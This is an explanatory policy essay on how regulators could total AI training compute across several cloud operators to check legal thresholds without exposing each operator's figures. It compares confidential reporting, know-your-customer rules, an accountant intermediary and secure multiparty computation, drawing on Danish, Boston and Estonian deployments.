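# Adding Up AI Compute Across Cloud and Data-Center Operators Without Revealing Each Operator's Figures

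## What a regulator would add up and what it would learn

Some AI laws apply only to models that took more than a set amount of computation, or compute, to train. Lawmakers count compute in operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on a chip, such as a multiplication. The company that trains or runs the model is the developer. It often rents its chips from operators, the companies that run AI chips in data centers for customers or for themselves. A developer with its own data centers is also an operator. If a developer uses several operators, each one knows how much compute it supplied but not the total.

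Cryptographic protocols can add up numbers without revealing them. In principle, a regulator could use one to learn whether total compute has crossed the legal threshold, without the regulator or other operators learning how much each operator supplied. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes a related suggestion, that operators could share information in a privacy-preserving way to detect developers that split a training run into smaller segments.

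Take four operators, A, B, C and D, that all serve one developer. The reporting threshold, meaning the number of operations above which a legal duty applies, is 10^26. In units of 10^24 operations that is 100, and the operators' figures in the same units are these:

| Operator | Compute supplied (10^24 operations) | H100 chips that would supply it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 14,500 |
| B | 31 | 11,900 |
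| C | 24 | 9,200 |
| D | 15 | 5,700 |
| Total | 108 | 41,300 |

Operator A supplied the most compute, but that was little more than a third of the threshold. The combined total crosses the threshold, though no operator can see this from its own figures. The arithmetic is the same whether developers divide their work this way for ordinary commercial reasons or to avoid notice. This example assumes for now that all these operations went into training a single model.

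### How an operator arrives at its figure

The chip counts in the table come from a calculation that an operator can do from its bills. Developers in the EU have official guidance on it in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). For compute measured from hardware, the European Commission (2025) gives the formula

C = N · L · H · U

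where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U the utilization, the share of that peak which the chips reach in practice. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each stretch of time separately and adds the results. Nothing in that last step depends on who owns the chips, so the same sum extends across operators.

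Here is one case worked through. The H100 is a data-center chip from Nvidia, and the Commission puts its peak speed at 989 trillion operations per second. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds. At 34 percent utilization one chip performs

989 × 10^12 × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.61 × 10^21 operations

and 10^26 divided by that is about 38,000 chips. Heim and colleagues, in a footnote, give about 60,000 for the same chip, the same 90 days and the same 34 percent. The footnote states no peak speed. To get 60,000 one would need a peak of roughly 630 trillion operations per second, or else a utilization nearer 22 percent, so 38,000 is the better number to carry forward. The Commission's own worked examples assume 50 percent utilization, which would bring the requirement down to 26,000.

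That spread matters when the total is close to the line. Suppose all four operators assumed 34 percent when the developer's chips really ran at 31. The true total is then 98, which is below the line. Other conventions can distort the total just as much. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, takes a chip's peak speed from the type of hardware and the number format in use, and an operator working from bills may have to guess the format. Chips also tend to perform a multiplication and an addition together as one instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts this as two operations but warns that some measuring tools count it as one. If only operator A used such a tool, it would report 19 instead of 38, and the total would be 89.

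Heim and colleagues call the estimate from bills "theoretical" compute, because it is based on what the chips could have done. The alternative is "empirical" compute, which an operator measures from the hardware. AI chips contain performance counters that record, for example, how many instructions they have executed, and an operator can combine these with records of how busy each chip was and for how long. If it cannot access the counters, it can use power draw or network traffic instead, though power draw is not simply proportional to the work done.

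Counters are more precise than billing data, but reading them may require the chip vendor's tools, and a developer could alter its software to distort some hardware measurements, though this would probably slow the software down. Every operator already has billing data, and Heim and colleagues judge it highly difficult or impossible for a customer to falsify.

For some large language models, a developer can also estimate training compute with a formula in the Commission's guidelines, which multiplies six by the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and by the number of tokens (the pieces of text that the model learns from). A model with one trillion parameters and 18 trillion tokens comes to 1.08 × 10^26 operations, the total in the example. Operators usually cannot do this calculation because they cannot look inside a customer's code and data, but a regulator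 could compare the developer's result with the operators' total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, lists agreement between measurement methods as one possible way to verify a declared figure.

The Commission accepts figures that are, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent, so even if an honest and careful developer reports 108, the true value could be anywhere from about 76 to 140. A protocol can add the four figures without error, but the total will be no more accurate than the figures.

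### The thresholds now in law

The EU AI Act sets the lowest threshold. Under Article 51(2), regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it could start enforcing them with fines. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

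California and New York both use a threshold of 10^26 operations. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act is not yet in force as of October 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In both states, the heavier duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 also required federal reporting at 10^26 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

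The example changes under EU law, where the threshold is 10 in the same units. Even operator D's 15 exceeds that alone, so no one needs a protocol to detect the crossing. To hide it, a developer would have to keep its compute at every operator below 10.

These numbers may also change. The EU act provides for updates to its threshold as technology develops. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the department must consider, including whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. Operators are the obvious candidates to do this because they hold their own records.

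### Developer, model and job

All three laws apply their threshold to a model, but operators bill by customer. The unit between the two is the job, one piece of work that a developer runs on one operator's chips, and a single model may take many jobs.

A developer's total can overstate the compute that went into any one model. If the developer in the example had trained two models, one with 60 units and one with 48, its total would still be 108, but neither model would be covered. A customer's total is, as Heim and colleagues describe it, an upper bound for any single workload. A total of 90 across all operators would therefore clear the developer, provided the figures were right and complete, while a total of 108 would only give the regulator a reason to ask. Totals per job can understate the compute that went into a model. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education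 (RAISE) Act*, as under California's definition, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If A, B and C ran the original training and D ran only the fine-tuning, the total for the original training alone would be 93.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended measuring only the main training run and excluding later stages, because fine-tuning then usually added only about 1 percent more compute (14 percent in the largest case they knew) and developers repeat it too often for re-measuring to be practical. Legislators chose to count later stages, and the small size of those stages has since become a weaker reason to exclude them. Erben and colleagues (2025) described newer training methods that blur the boundary between the main run and what follows it.

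The harder problem for an operator is that its chips do a lot of work that the law doesn't count. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer need not count safety evaluations, failed experiments, the training of auxiliary models that only help to train the main one, or the recomputing of intermediate results that a program deleted to save memory. Hardware counters register all of this work. If it made up 9 of the 108 units, the model's countable total would be 99. Operators can also miss work that does count. A developer that uses one model to generate private training data for another must include the compute for all the samples, even those it discards. To the operator, that job may look like ordinary use of a finished model, so an operator that reported only what resembled training would omit it.

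So operators can readily supply at most a total per developer, and for most of what follows the 108 is such a total. To get a total per model, someone has to recognise which jobs belong to the same model.

### Totals and rates

A regulator would also need to distinguish total operations, which measure training compute, from operations per second, which measure a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, an older chip, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second.

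The 2023 executive order used both measures. Besides setting a threshold for training, it required companies to report any computing cluster with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second and fast enough internal networking. About 101,000 H100s have that capacity at their rated peak speed. At 34 percent utilization, they would need 34 days to perform 10^26 operations, but companies had to report a cluster they owned whether or not anyone trained a model on it.

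Heim and colleagues want operators to record rates as well as totals, because a rate can expose a developer that moves from one operator to the next. Suppose the developer in the example rents 38,000 chips from A for 34 days, then moves the half-trained model to B for 28 days, and so on. A's total stops at 38, well short of the threshold of 100, but A can see that its customer was computing fast enough to reach the threshold in 90 days. If the developer instead uses all four operators at once, as in the table, A sees only 14,500 chips and a rate that would take about eight months to reach the threshold. A rule about rates catches the first pattern much more easily than the second, while adding up totals across operators catches both.

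Operators would have to agree to carry their figures forward from one report to the next, because the legal count covers a model's whole training and does not restart each quarter. Otherwise, a slow enough training run would never show up in the totals.

### An imaginary trusted party

Suppose the four operators and the regulator all trusted one outsider. Each operator would privately give the outsider its figure, and the outsider would add the figures and announce only the result that everyone had agreed to release. Cryptographers use this imaginary trusted party as the standard for real protocols. A protocol is secure if taking part lets no party work out more than it could from its own figure and the trusted party's announcement. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is the general name for protocols that meet this standard when computing a function of the parties' private inputs.

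A real trusted party could add up the figures instead, and the regulator could take that role itself under a duty of confidentiality. MPC is for cases where people do not want anyone to hold all four figures.

The ideal has limits that every protocol inherits. The trusted party adds whatever it receives, so an operator that hands over a false figure spoils the answer. And the answer itself carries information, which makes the choice of answer as important as the choice of protocol. There are three candidates:

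1. The exact total. The regulator learns 108. It can see that the developer is 8 percent over and can set that against the likely error in the measurements.
2. One yes-or-no bit. The regulator learns "yes", and would learn the same from a total of 101 or 900. This hides more, but the regulator can no longer judge how close the case is. If it wants to catch every crossing that a 30 percent error could conceal, it has to ask whether the total exceeds 77.
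3. The names of the developers above the threshold. Suppose a second developer used 5 units at A, 60 at B, none at C and 20 at D. Its total is 85, so the regulator receives the first developer's name and never hears of the second.

To get either of the first two answers, the regulator must already have picked a developer to ask about, and the operators will normally find out which one. To get a list of names, it doesn't need to suspect anyone in advance, but the protocol has to match customer records from four companies before it can add anything, which is much more work than summing four numbers.

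How hard it is to replace the trusted party with a real protocol depends on how the participants behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way, for instance by sending inconsistent messages or dropping out halfway.

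## The view that operators should report to the regulator in confidence

The simplest way to get a trusted party is to appoint the regulator, and nobody would have to design a protocol. Each operator would send the regulator one line per large customer, giving the customer's name, the period and the number of operations supplied. An official bound to secrecy would then add up the operations for each customer. In the example, the official would get a total of 108 and write to the developer.

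Reporting to the regulator in confidence gives up less secrecy than it seems to. The developer pays all four bills, so it already knows all four figures. If the law also requires the developer to declare its compute, as EU law does, an honest developer has already given the regulator the total, and the operators' reports add only how it divides among suppliers. The reports are mainly useful for detecting a developer that declares too little or nothing at all. Heim and colleagues observe that oversight of AI companies often depends on what the companies report about themselves, and that the companies have growing incentives to obscure the results.

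The regulator would also have few developers to follow. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) estimated that a training run above 10^26 operations would cost at least $350 million, assuming $5 per H100 per hour. They counted fewer than a dozen organisations working at that scale. They also noted that anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the operator first, so operators know their biggest customers by name. The count is three years old, and Heim and Egan expected it to grow, but even a tenfold increase would mean fewer than 120 developers.

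An official who sees the separate figures can also check them. If A reports 19 instead of 38, the official can ask why 14,500 H100s did so little computation in 90 days, and may trace the shortfall to A's measuring tool. If C and D each list an unfamiliar customer, the official can look up who owns the two companies, then demand documents from the developer or compare the total with the developer's own estimate. A regulator that had received only a "yes" would have to start that inquiry without these leads.

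### A know-your-customer scheme for compute

Banks must establish who their clients are before serving them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed the same duty for operators that rent out AI chips, and suggested that it might extend to companies that use their own chips.

Under this scheme, an operator keeps a running count of each customer's chip-hours and converts it to operations. It sets warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. Before a customer reaches the threshold, the operator checks its incorporation papers, directors and beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it. It also asks in general terms what the compute is for and whether the customer sublets any. If a customer reaches the threshold without passing these checks, the operator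 cuts off its access. The operator reports customers to a new unit of the Commerce Department if they match a profile the government has defined as high-risk, for instance because they appear on the US list of restricted foreign entities or cannot explain their funding. The operator never looks at a customer's code or data.

Egan and Heim warn that a developer's total may be two to four times the compute of the final training run, because development involves many rounds of refinement. By that estimate, the final run in the example could account for 27 to 54 of the 108 units. This uncertainty is another reason to want an official who can ask how much of the total went to the final run.

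However, this scheme would miss the case in the example. A's 38 units are below the 50 percent warning, so none of the four operators would notice anything. Egan and Heim knew about this problem, called structuring in finance, and proposed that operators share information to find customers who buy from several of them. They suggested private set intersection, a protocol that finds the entries two lists have in common without revealing the rest. Two months later, Heim and Egan's comment proposed more specifically that operators share information on customers approaching the threshold, with each operator learning only whether such a customer was also buying significant amounts elsewhere.

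This leaves open what counts as approaching the threshold. If operators report every customer above some floor, a developer can hide almost that much at each operator. With a floor of 50 units, it can hide nearly 150 across three operators. With a floor of 10, it needs more than ten operators to hide 100, and with a floor of 1 it needs more than a hundred. But one unit costs about 3.5 million dollars at Heim and Egan's price, so a floor of 1 would bring in many customers who will never train a frontier model. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, and if they were right, a fairly low floor would add few customers to the reports. Confidential reporting therefore works best if operators routinely report every customer above a low floor, which is more than the know-your-customer scheme would require.

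Heim and Egan did want the government to monitor smaller users, but in less detail. Every six months, operators would tell the Commerce Department how much compute customers in each region had contracted for. The information would go only from industry to government, which they thought would also ease antitrust concerns. A sudden rise in small orders from one country might then suggest that a developer was splitting its orders, but regional totals would not identify the developer.

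### How US banks add up cash

The closest existing model is the US rule on reporting cash transactions. A bank must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. If the bank knows that several transactions in one business day are by or for the same person, it must add them up across all its US branches, with separate totals for cash paid in and cash paid out. For example, if a customer deposits $4,000 in cash at one branch, $3,500 at a second and $3,000 at a third in one day, the total is $10,500, and the bank must file a report within 15 days. FinCEN keeps the reports from every bank in one database, which investigators can search by name.

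If the same three deposits are made at three different banks, each bank sees less than 10,000 dollars, none has to file a cash report, and FinCEN receives nothing to add up. The rule combines deposits only within a single bank, so a copy of it for compute would fail to add up compute split across operators.

US law deals with the remaining gap in two other ways. Banks must report suspicious activity even when the sums are below the cash limit, and breaking up transactions to avoid a report is a crime. Congress created that offence in 1986, not in the PATRIOT Act of 2001 as Egan and Heim say. A similar offence for compute would be harder to prove, because developers have ordinary commercial reasons to use several operators and a prosecutor would have to show that the purpose was to avoid the report. But compute is easier to police than cash in one respect. A bank's count starts again each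 day, while a model's compute accumulates for as long as training lasts, so a developer gains nothing by waiting a day.

According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the cash rule from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reports rose sharply, and so did customers' efforts to avoid them.

Critics of know-your-customer rules usually point to the cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022, along with a proposed FinCEN budget of $229 million and 350 staff. Most of that expense comes from volume. FinCEN receives around 20 million cash reports a year, while four operators reporting on a hundred developers every quarter would produce at most 1,600 lines a year.

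### What lawmakers have asked of operators

The threshold laws in the EU, California and New York impose duties on developers. Governments' concern with operators has mostly been that foreign customers might rent chips they cannot legally buy or use American servers for cyberattacks.

Executive Order 14110 followed that pattern. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules under which US cloud operators would report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The initial threshold was 10^26 operations. The department published its proposal on 29 January 2024. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a report would have disclosed the existence of the training run and the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. Operators would have had to report only what they knew, with no duty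 to investigate. In the example, no operator sees more than 38 units, so probably none would have known that it had something to report, even if the developer had been foreign.

Another criticism was that the proposed measures would be ineffective. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued this in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), though it accepted the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American clouds. In September 2024, after a pilot survey earlier that year, the department made a second proposal, for mandatory reports on advanced models and large computing clusters. Campus Technology's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes Mandatory Reporting Requirement for AI, Cloud Providers* (2024) quotes the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, describing it as a way to keep pace with the technology.

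President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training runs. An order from his first term that asks cloud operators to verify foreign customers' identities remained in place. In the autumn of 2025, Lu still treated the January 2024 text as a draft, and no final version of either proposal is known.

California came closest to imposing a duty that also covered domestic customers. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made operators of large clusters check the identity and purpose of any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model. They would have had to keep the records for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request. Its successor, SB 53, omitted these requirements for operators.

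Congress took up the foreign-customer question again in 2026. Draft text before the U.S. Congress (2026), dated 11 January, would make cloud operators verify their foreign customers and pass some of those verifications to the intelligence agencies and the federal cybersecurity agency. In June two members of the House introduced the Cloud Security Act, but accounts of it do not quite match. In House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Close Loophole* (2026), one sponsor says the bill would require operators to verify their users' identities. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), it would let operators voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. The other sponsor said it gives companies "the legal clarity they need" to report, which also fits voluntary reporting better than a requirement.

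Another bill from that June, H.R. 9183, would require every AI data center above 50 megawatts to report its environmental effects to the Environmental Protection Agency each year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The agency would publish the reports but withhold confidential commercial information. Under the confidential-reporting view, operators would report their compute in a similar way, but the regulator would not publish the reports.

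In the latest federal step, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule as addressing a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through overseas data centers. It mentions no duty to report customers' compute.

In the EU, Article 52 of the AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the compute condition, or once it knows that the model will. Article 91 lets the Commission demand further information from the developer. Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, ask only for data they strictly need, secure what they receive and delete it when they no longer need it. These articles are in force, and a law requiring operators to report could use Article 78's confidentiality rules almost unchanged. As of December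 2026, however, neither the EU nor the US is known to have a law in force that makes operators routinely report a customer's total compute, so the four figures in the example would stay with the operators.

### Usage figures and the US Constitution

A US law could probably require operators to report those figures. In a student note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu distinguishes objective usage figures, which Lu thinks the government can require, from the content of a customer's work, which is much better protected.

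In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches do not protect the numbers a person dials, because the caller hands them to the telephone company, which records them for its own business. Lu reasons that the amount of compute a customer buys is likewise unprotected, since operators need it for billing. Training data is different, especially if the customer has encrypted it and kept the key. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court declined to treat phone location records like dialled numbers, and Lu takes this as a sign that judges would also protect encrypted files in the cloud. A law that made operators search such files might turn them into agents of the government, bound by the same limits as the police.

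Operators could object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. Courts are lenient when a business has to disclose facts that are undisputed and not too burdensome to supply, a test that goes back to *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising. A report of how many operations a customer used should pass this test, but a judgement on whether a model could be used for cyberattacks might not, because it is an opinion. This was a weakness of the January 2024 proposal. Lu expects that an order to build a way around customers' encryption would fail, since it would force operators to write code that contradicts their promises of privacy.

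No court has yet ruled on compute reports, so all of this is prediction by analogy. The analogy fits the example well, though, because the operators' four figures are billing facts. If the law told operators to leave out safety evaluations, or to work out which jobs belonged to the same model, they would need to know what the customer was doing. That would move the reports towards the doubtful side of Lu's line. Lu concedes that a regulator confined to the safe side learns less about risk.

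### Leaks and later uses

A regulator can keep operators' reports confidential only if its computers are secure. In February 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, found that intruders had used an administrator's account to get into its staff's email. It disclosed the incident that month and told Congress on 8 April that it was a major one. The emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Bloomberg reported that the intruders had been reading the mail of about 100 officials since June 2023 and had access to some 150,000 messages. Later in April, Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY had cut back the information they sent to the OCC electronically.

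That last reaction should worry supporters of confidential reporting, because the firms withheld data from a regulator with far more experience of keeping secrets than any AI office has. But the examiners' mailboxes held years of discussion about the weak points of individual banks, while a compute report is one line. Using Heim and Egan's price, a rival could work out from A's line that the developer had spent about 133 million dollars there. All of A's lines together would list its largest customers, and that list would be worth stealing. A regulator could keep such a small file off email and the internet, and the figures would lose much of their commercial value within a year or two.

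Information can also spread through lawful use. Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal official who discloses confidential business information without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and loses their job. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies refuse public requests for the same material. Both rules cover disclosure to outsiders, and neither by itself stops another agency from using compute reports in a tax or trade case. US export law makes licence applications confidential but gives congressional committees access to them, and lets a committee publish them if it finds that secrecy would be against the national interest. In November 2026 the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released export licensing records. Lau and colleagues report that these showed the Commerce Department had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. An operator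 could reasonably doubt that its own customer figures would be safer.

A federal statute on official statistics sets stronger limits. When an agency collects data under a pledge to use it only for statistics, the statute bars any other use, and wilful disclosure carries up to five years in prison. The same rule would bar the regulator from acting against the developer in the example, so a compute law would need its own wording. That law could name the one permitted use, forbid transfers to other agencies and set a date for deletion. The date could not come too early, because the regulator has to keep A's figure of 38 until the developer has finished the model. A later Congress could also change the permitted use while the old figures were still on file.

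### An accountant in between

Operators that distrust the regulator could send their figures to an independent accountant instead. The accountant would check the four figures against invoices, ask A about its 19, add everything up and tell the regulator that the total exceeds 100. A licensed professional would then be doing the job of the imaginary trusted party. Because the regulator would never hold the individual figures, an intruder there could not steal them and an official could not later use them for another purpose.

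But the accountant would hold the same file and be just as attractive a target. A professional duty of secrecy also may not protect the file from the government. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the tax authority demanded an auditor's working papers on a client, and the Supreme Court refused to recognise a privilege that would have protected them. A statute would therefore have to bar the regulator from summoning the accountant's papers. It would also have to specify who chooses and pays the accountant, since a firm that depends on the operators for its fees may not question their figures closely.

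The regulator would lose the main attraction of confidential reporting, the chance to question the figures and combine them with other evidence. The law could restore some of this by requiring the accountant to disclose the operators' separate figures if the total exceeded the threshold. With a total of 108, the accountant would give all four figures to the regulator, who could then start asking questions. If the total stayed below the threshold, as with the second developer's 85, the accountant would keep the figures sealed and destroy them once training ended.

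## The view that nobody should see the separate figures

A regulator or an accountant who adds up the operators' figures has a file that someone can steal, subpoena or use for another purpose. The four operators could avoid creating that file by computing the total together through secure multiparty computation, so that nobody would ever have all four figures in one place.

There are two arguments for letting nobody see the separate figures. The first, from Heim and colleagues, concerns what operators would learn from each other. They point out that an operator can fairly easily spot a training run spread over its own data centers, but that combining records with competitors is much harder. They call for a technical framework that would let operators exchange information privately, with commercial sensitivities and antitrust law in mind, and leave the protocol to later research. Under their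 proposal, operators would still report a customer to the government when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

The view also concerns what governments would learn. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that new technology could let a regulator learn only whether a computation followed the rules, perhaps from a single bit. They argue that if this proved feasible and secure, governments would find it much harder to use compute rules for surveillance.

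Sastry and colleagues add that such technology could make new agreements possible. In arms control, each state wants proof that the other is complying but does not want inspectors to learn its own secrets. Nuclear inspectors address this with an information barrier, which gives them just enough information about a warhead to check it against the agreement. Similarly, an operator that would refuse to hand over its customer list might agree to help answer one question about one customer.

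Supporters of this view also dispute the complaint that a bare "yes" gives an official no leads, arguing that the official can take the "yes" to the developer and demand its records.

However, a private protocol could make monitoring easier to expand. Research on verifying compute use is dual-use, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), because some methods could enable far-reaching control and monitoring of AI chips. Once four operators had installed the software, a regulator could ask about a threshold of 50 the following year, or ask every week. The operators could refuse a new question only while the law allowed it.

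### What a rival could read in the figures

If the operators shared a spreadsheet instead of using cryptography, B would learn that the developer buys 38 units from A, about 35 percent of the developer's compute. B could then price its next offer to win that business. If A's figure fell to 20 in a later period of the same length, B would also know that A needed new customers for about 6,900 H100s and might soon offer discounts. Operators currently keep such information private. Sastry and colleagues note that they often publish little about the location, capacity and operation of their large data centers.

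Disclosure could also hurt the developer, because some operators train their own models or have close ties to a company that does. If B had a stake in a rival, it could track the total and estimate when the developer's next model would be ready.

Competition authorities worry instead that shared figures might help operators stop competing. Suppose all four operators charge $5 per H100 per hour without ever having agreed to. B could profit by quietly offering the developer a discount if A took six months to notice. But if A receives last month's figures for every customer, it can see B's sales jump and cut its own price at once. B would then gain little from the discount and might not offer it. Year-old figures or industry-wide totals would not give A this warning. The authorities therefore worry most about exchanges of recent data on individual firms, especially in markets with few sellers.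 Such an exchange can be unlawful even if nobody has agreed on a price.

Until 2023, the US antitrust agencies had a rough test for this in their guidelines on health care, which other industries also followed. Competitors could normally take part in a survey of prices or costs if a third party ran it and the data were more than three months old. Each published statistic also had to draw on at least five firms, with none accounting for more than a quarter of it. The four operators would have failed both of these last requirements, because there are fewer than five of them and A and B each supply more than a quarter of the total.

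The antitrust argument applies to operators telling each other their figures, and it has little force against telling the regulator. Operator A learns nothing about operator B when B reports confidentially to an official. Anyone who prefers a protocol to confidential reporting needs a further reason, such as distrust of the regulator, fear of leaks or the lack of an official whom all the operators accept. A protocol can also raise the antitrust problem again if it gives operators the exact total. If the total were 108, A could subtract its own 38 and learn that its three competitors had supplied 70 between them. Sending the total only to the regulator would avoid this.

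### Three joint computations outside the laboratory

Cryptographers worked out the general theory of multiparty computation in the 1980s, but hardly anyone used it in practice for about twenty years. The first large application was an auction for Danish sugar-beet farmers.

Danisco, Denmark's only beet processor, bought beets under contracts that farmers could trade among themselves. When the EU cut its support for beet growing, farmers needed a national market for these contracts, and someone had to collect the bids. Farmers were reluctant to let Danisco do it, because a bid gives clues about a farm's finances and Danisco was renegotiating its terms with them. But an auction without Danisco was unacceptable, since it administered the contracts and held some as security for farmers' debts. Hiring a consultancy would have been very expensive.

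In *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?*, Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues describe the solution, which was to divide the auctioneer's job among three servers. Danisco ran one, the growers' association ran another, and the researchers ran the third. On 14 January 2008, the servers processed bids from 1,229 farmers, each stating how much they would buy or sell at up to 4,000 possible prices. A program on each farmer's computer split every number into secret shares, random-looking numbers that reveal a value only when enough of them are combined. The servers then found the price at which supply met demand, and about 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands. The researchers did not time the auction itself, but in tests on the three laptops used as servers, with random bids from up to 3,000 farmers, the computation took less than an hour and a half.

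Like the auction, a compute protocol would need to add hidden figures and compare hidden totals. The auction handled around nine million numbers and needed about 12 comparisons. The example has four numbers and needs one comparison, so computing power is not an obstacle.

Bogetoft and colleagues thought the main benefit came during the negotiations. Because nobody would hold the bids, Danisco and the growers did not have to agree on who could open the file or who would be liable for a leak. In a survey, about 80 percent of the farmers who responded said it was important to keep their bids confidential. The researchers had built the system for free, though, and they concede that the auction did not show that the technology was commercially viable.

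Boston used a simpler method to measure pay gaps. A council set up by the mayor wanted salary data from local employers, but at first no outside organisation would risk receiving it. Boston University then offered to run a server that would never receive the real figures. Each company added large random numbers, called masks, to its pay totals, then sent the masked totals to the university and the masks to a second organisation. Neither organisation could work out a company's figures unless the two colluded.

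The council ran this computation in 2015, 2016 and 2017, according to Lapets, Jansen and colleagues in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*. In 2017, 114 companies contributed data on 166,705 employees, about 16 percent of the Greater Boston workforce. For every dollar a white man earned, white women earned 75 cents, Asian women 71, Black women 52 and Hispanic women 49. The council repeated the exercise in later years and reported in 2023 that the overall gap between men and women had narrowed from 30 cents to 21 (Wojtanik, 2023, *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline*).

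A computer can add up masked totals in almost no time, but collecting the right numbers takes much longer. In a related project, nine companies had a week in March 2018 to submit their spending with minority-owned businesses. At least one had trouble because the software could not accept a figure above about 4.3 billion. The team recovered from this, but Lapets and colleagues warn that a contributor's mistake is often impossible to undo, because nobody can look at the separate entries. An operator that reported its compute in single operations would enter a 26-digit number, so a compute protocol would have to fix its units in advance.

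Massachusetts has since moved towards a compulsory version. A law signed in 2024 requires employers with 100 or more workers to submit wage data, and the state chose Boston University's system to produce the combined reports, according to the university's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*. This is the closest of these cases to a legal duty on operators. But the reports will show only the statewide pay gap, whereas a compute protocol would have to single out a developer.

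The Estonian study shows that joint computation can also match records held by different bodies. In 2015, statisticians wanted to know whether students who took jobs were less likely to graduate on time. The education ministry had the study records and the tax board had the wage records, but tax secrecy stopped the board from sharing individuals' figures. *Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how the two bodies uploaded secret shares of more than ten million tax records and 600,000 education records to three servers. The state information-system authority, the finance ministry's computing center and Cybernetica, which had developed the software, each ran one server.

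The servers spent most of the time getting the records into a usable form and joining them, without anyone seeing the contents. The study found a link between higher education and higher income, according to Cybernetica's *Track Big Data For Governments and Education*. The statisticians ran a parallel study with the tax board's usual method, which leaves out people whose combination of characteristics is too rare. That study lost 10 to 30 percent of the sample, depending on the group.

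The Estonian officials' reactions are encouraging for anyone who wants to do the same with compute. After a lengthy review, the data protection inspectorate accepted the safeguards. Cybernetica reports that the inspectorate concluded the system did not process personally identifiable information in the legal sense, and that the tax board inspected the source code. Operators' lawyers would probably ask a similar question about whether sending out secret shares of a customer's usage counts as disclosing it. The Estonian decision doesn't settle this for contracts or for other countries' laws, but it shows that a careful authority can be persuaded.

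The ministry gave the tax board a list of the students directly, to avoid processing the taxes of everyone in Estonia. Similarly, the operators in a compute protocol would normally learn which developer the regulator was asking about.

These three systems may also give an overly optimistic picture, because they are the ones that reached the public. Bogdanov and colleagues mention other projects whose technology was ready but which met resistance when people tried to deploy them.

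No participant in the three systems badly wanted to hide the answer. The farmers wanted the auction to produce a good price, the Boston companies had joined voluntarily, and the Estonian ministry and tax board had no stake in whether working students graduated. All three systems also relied on the parties being no worse than semi-honest. In Denmark, the researchers judged the risk of bidders cheating too small to justify guarding against it.

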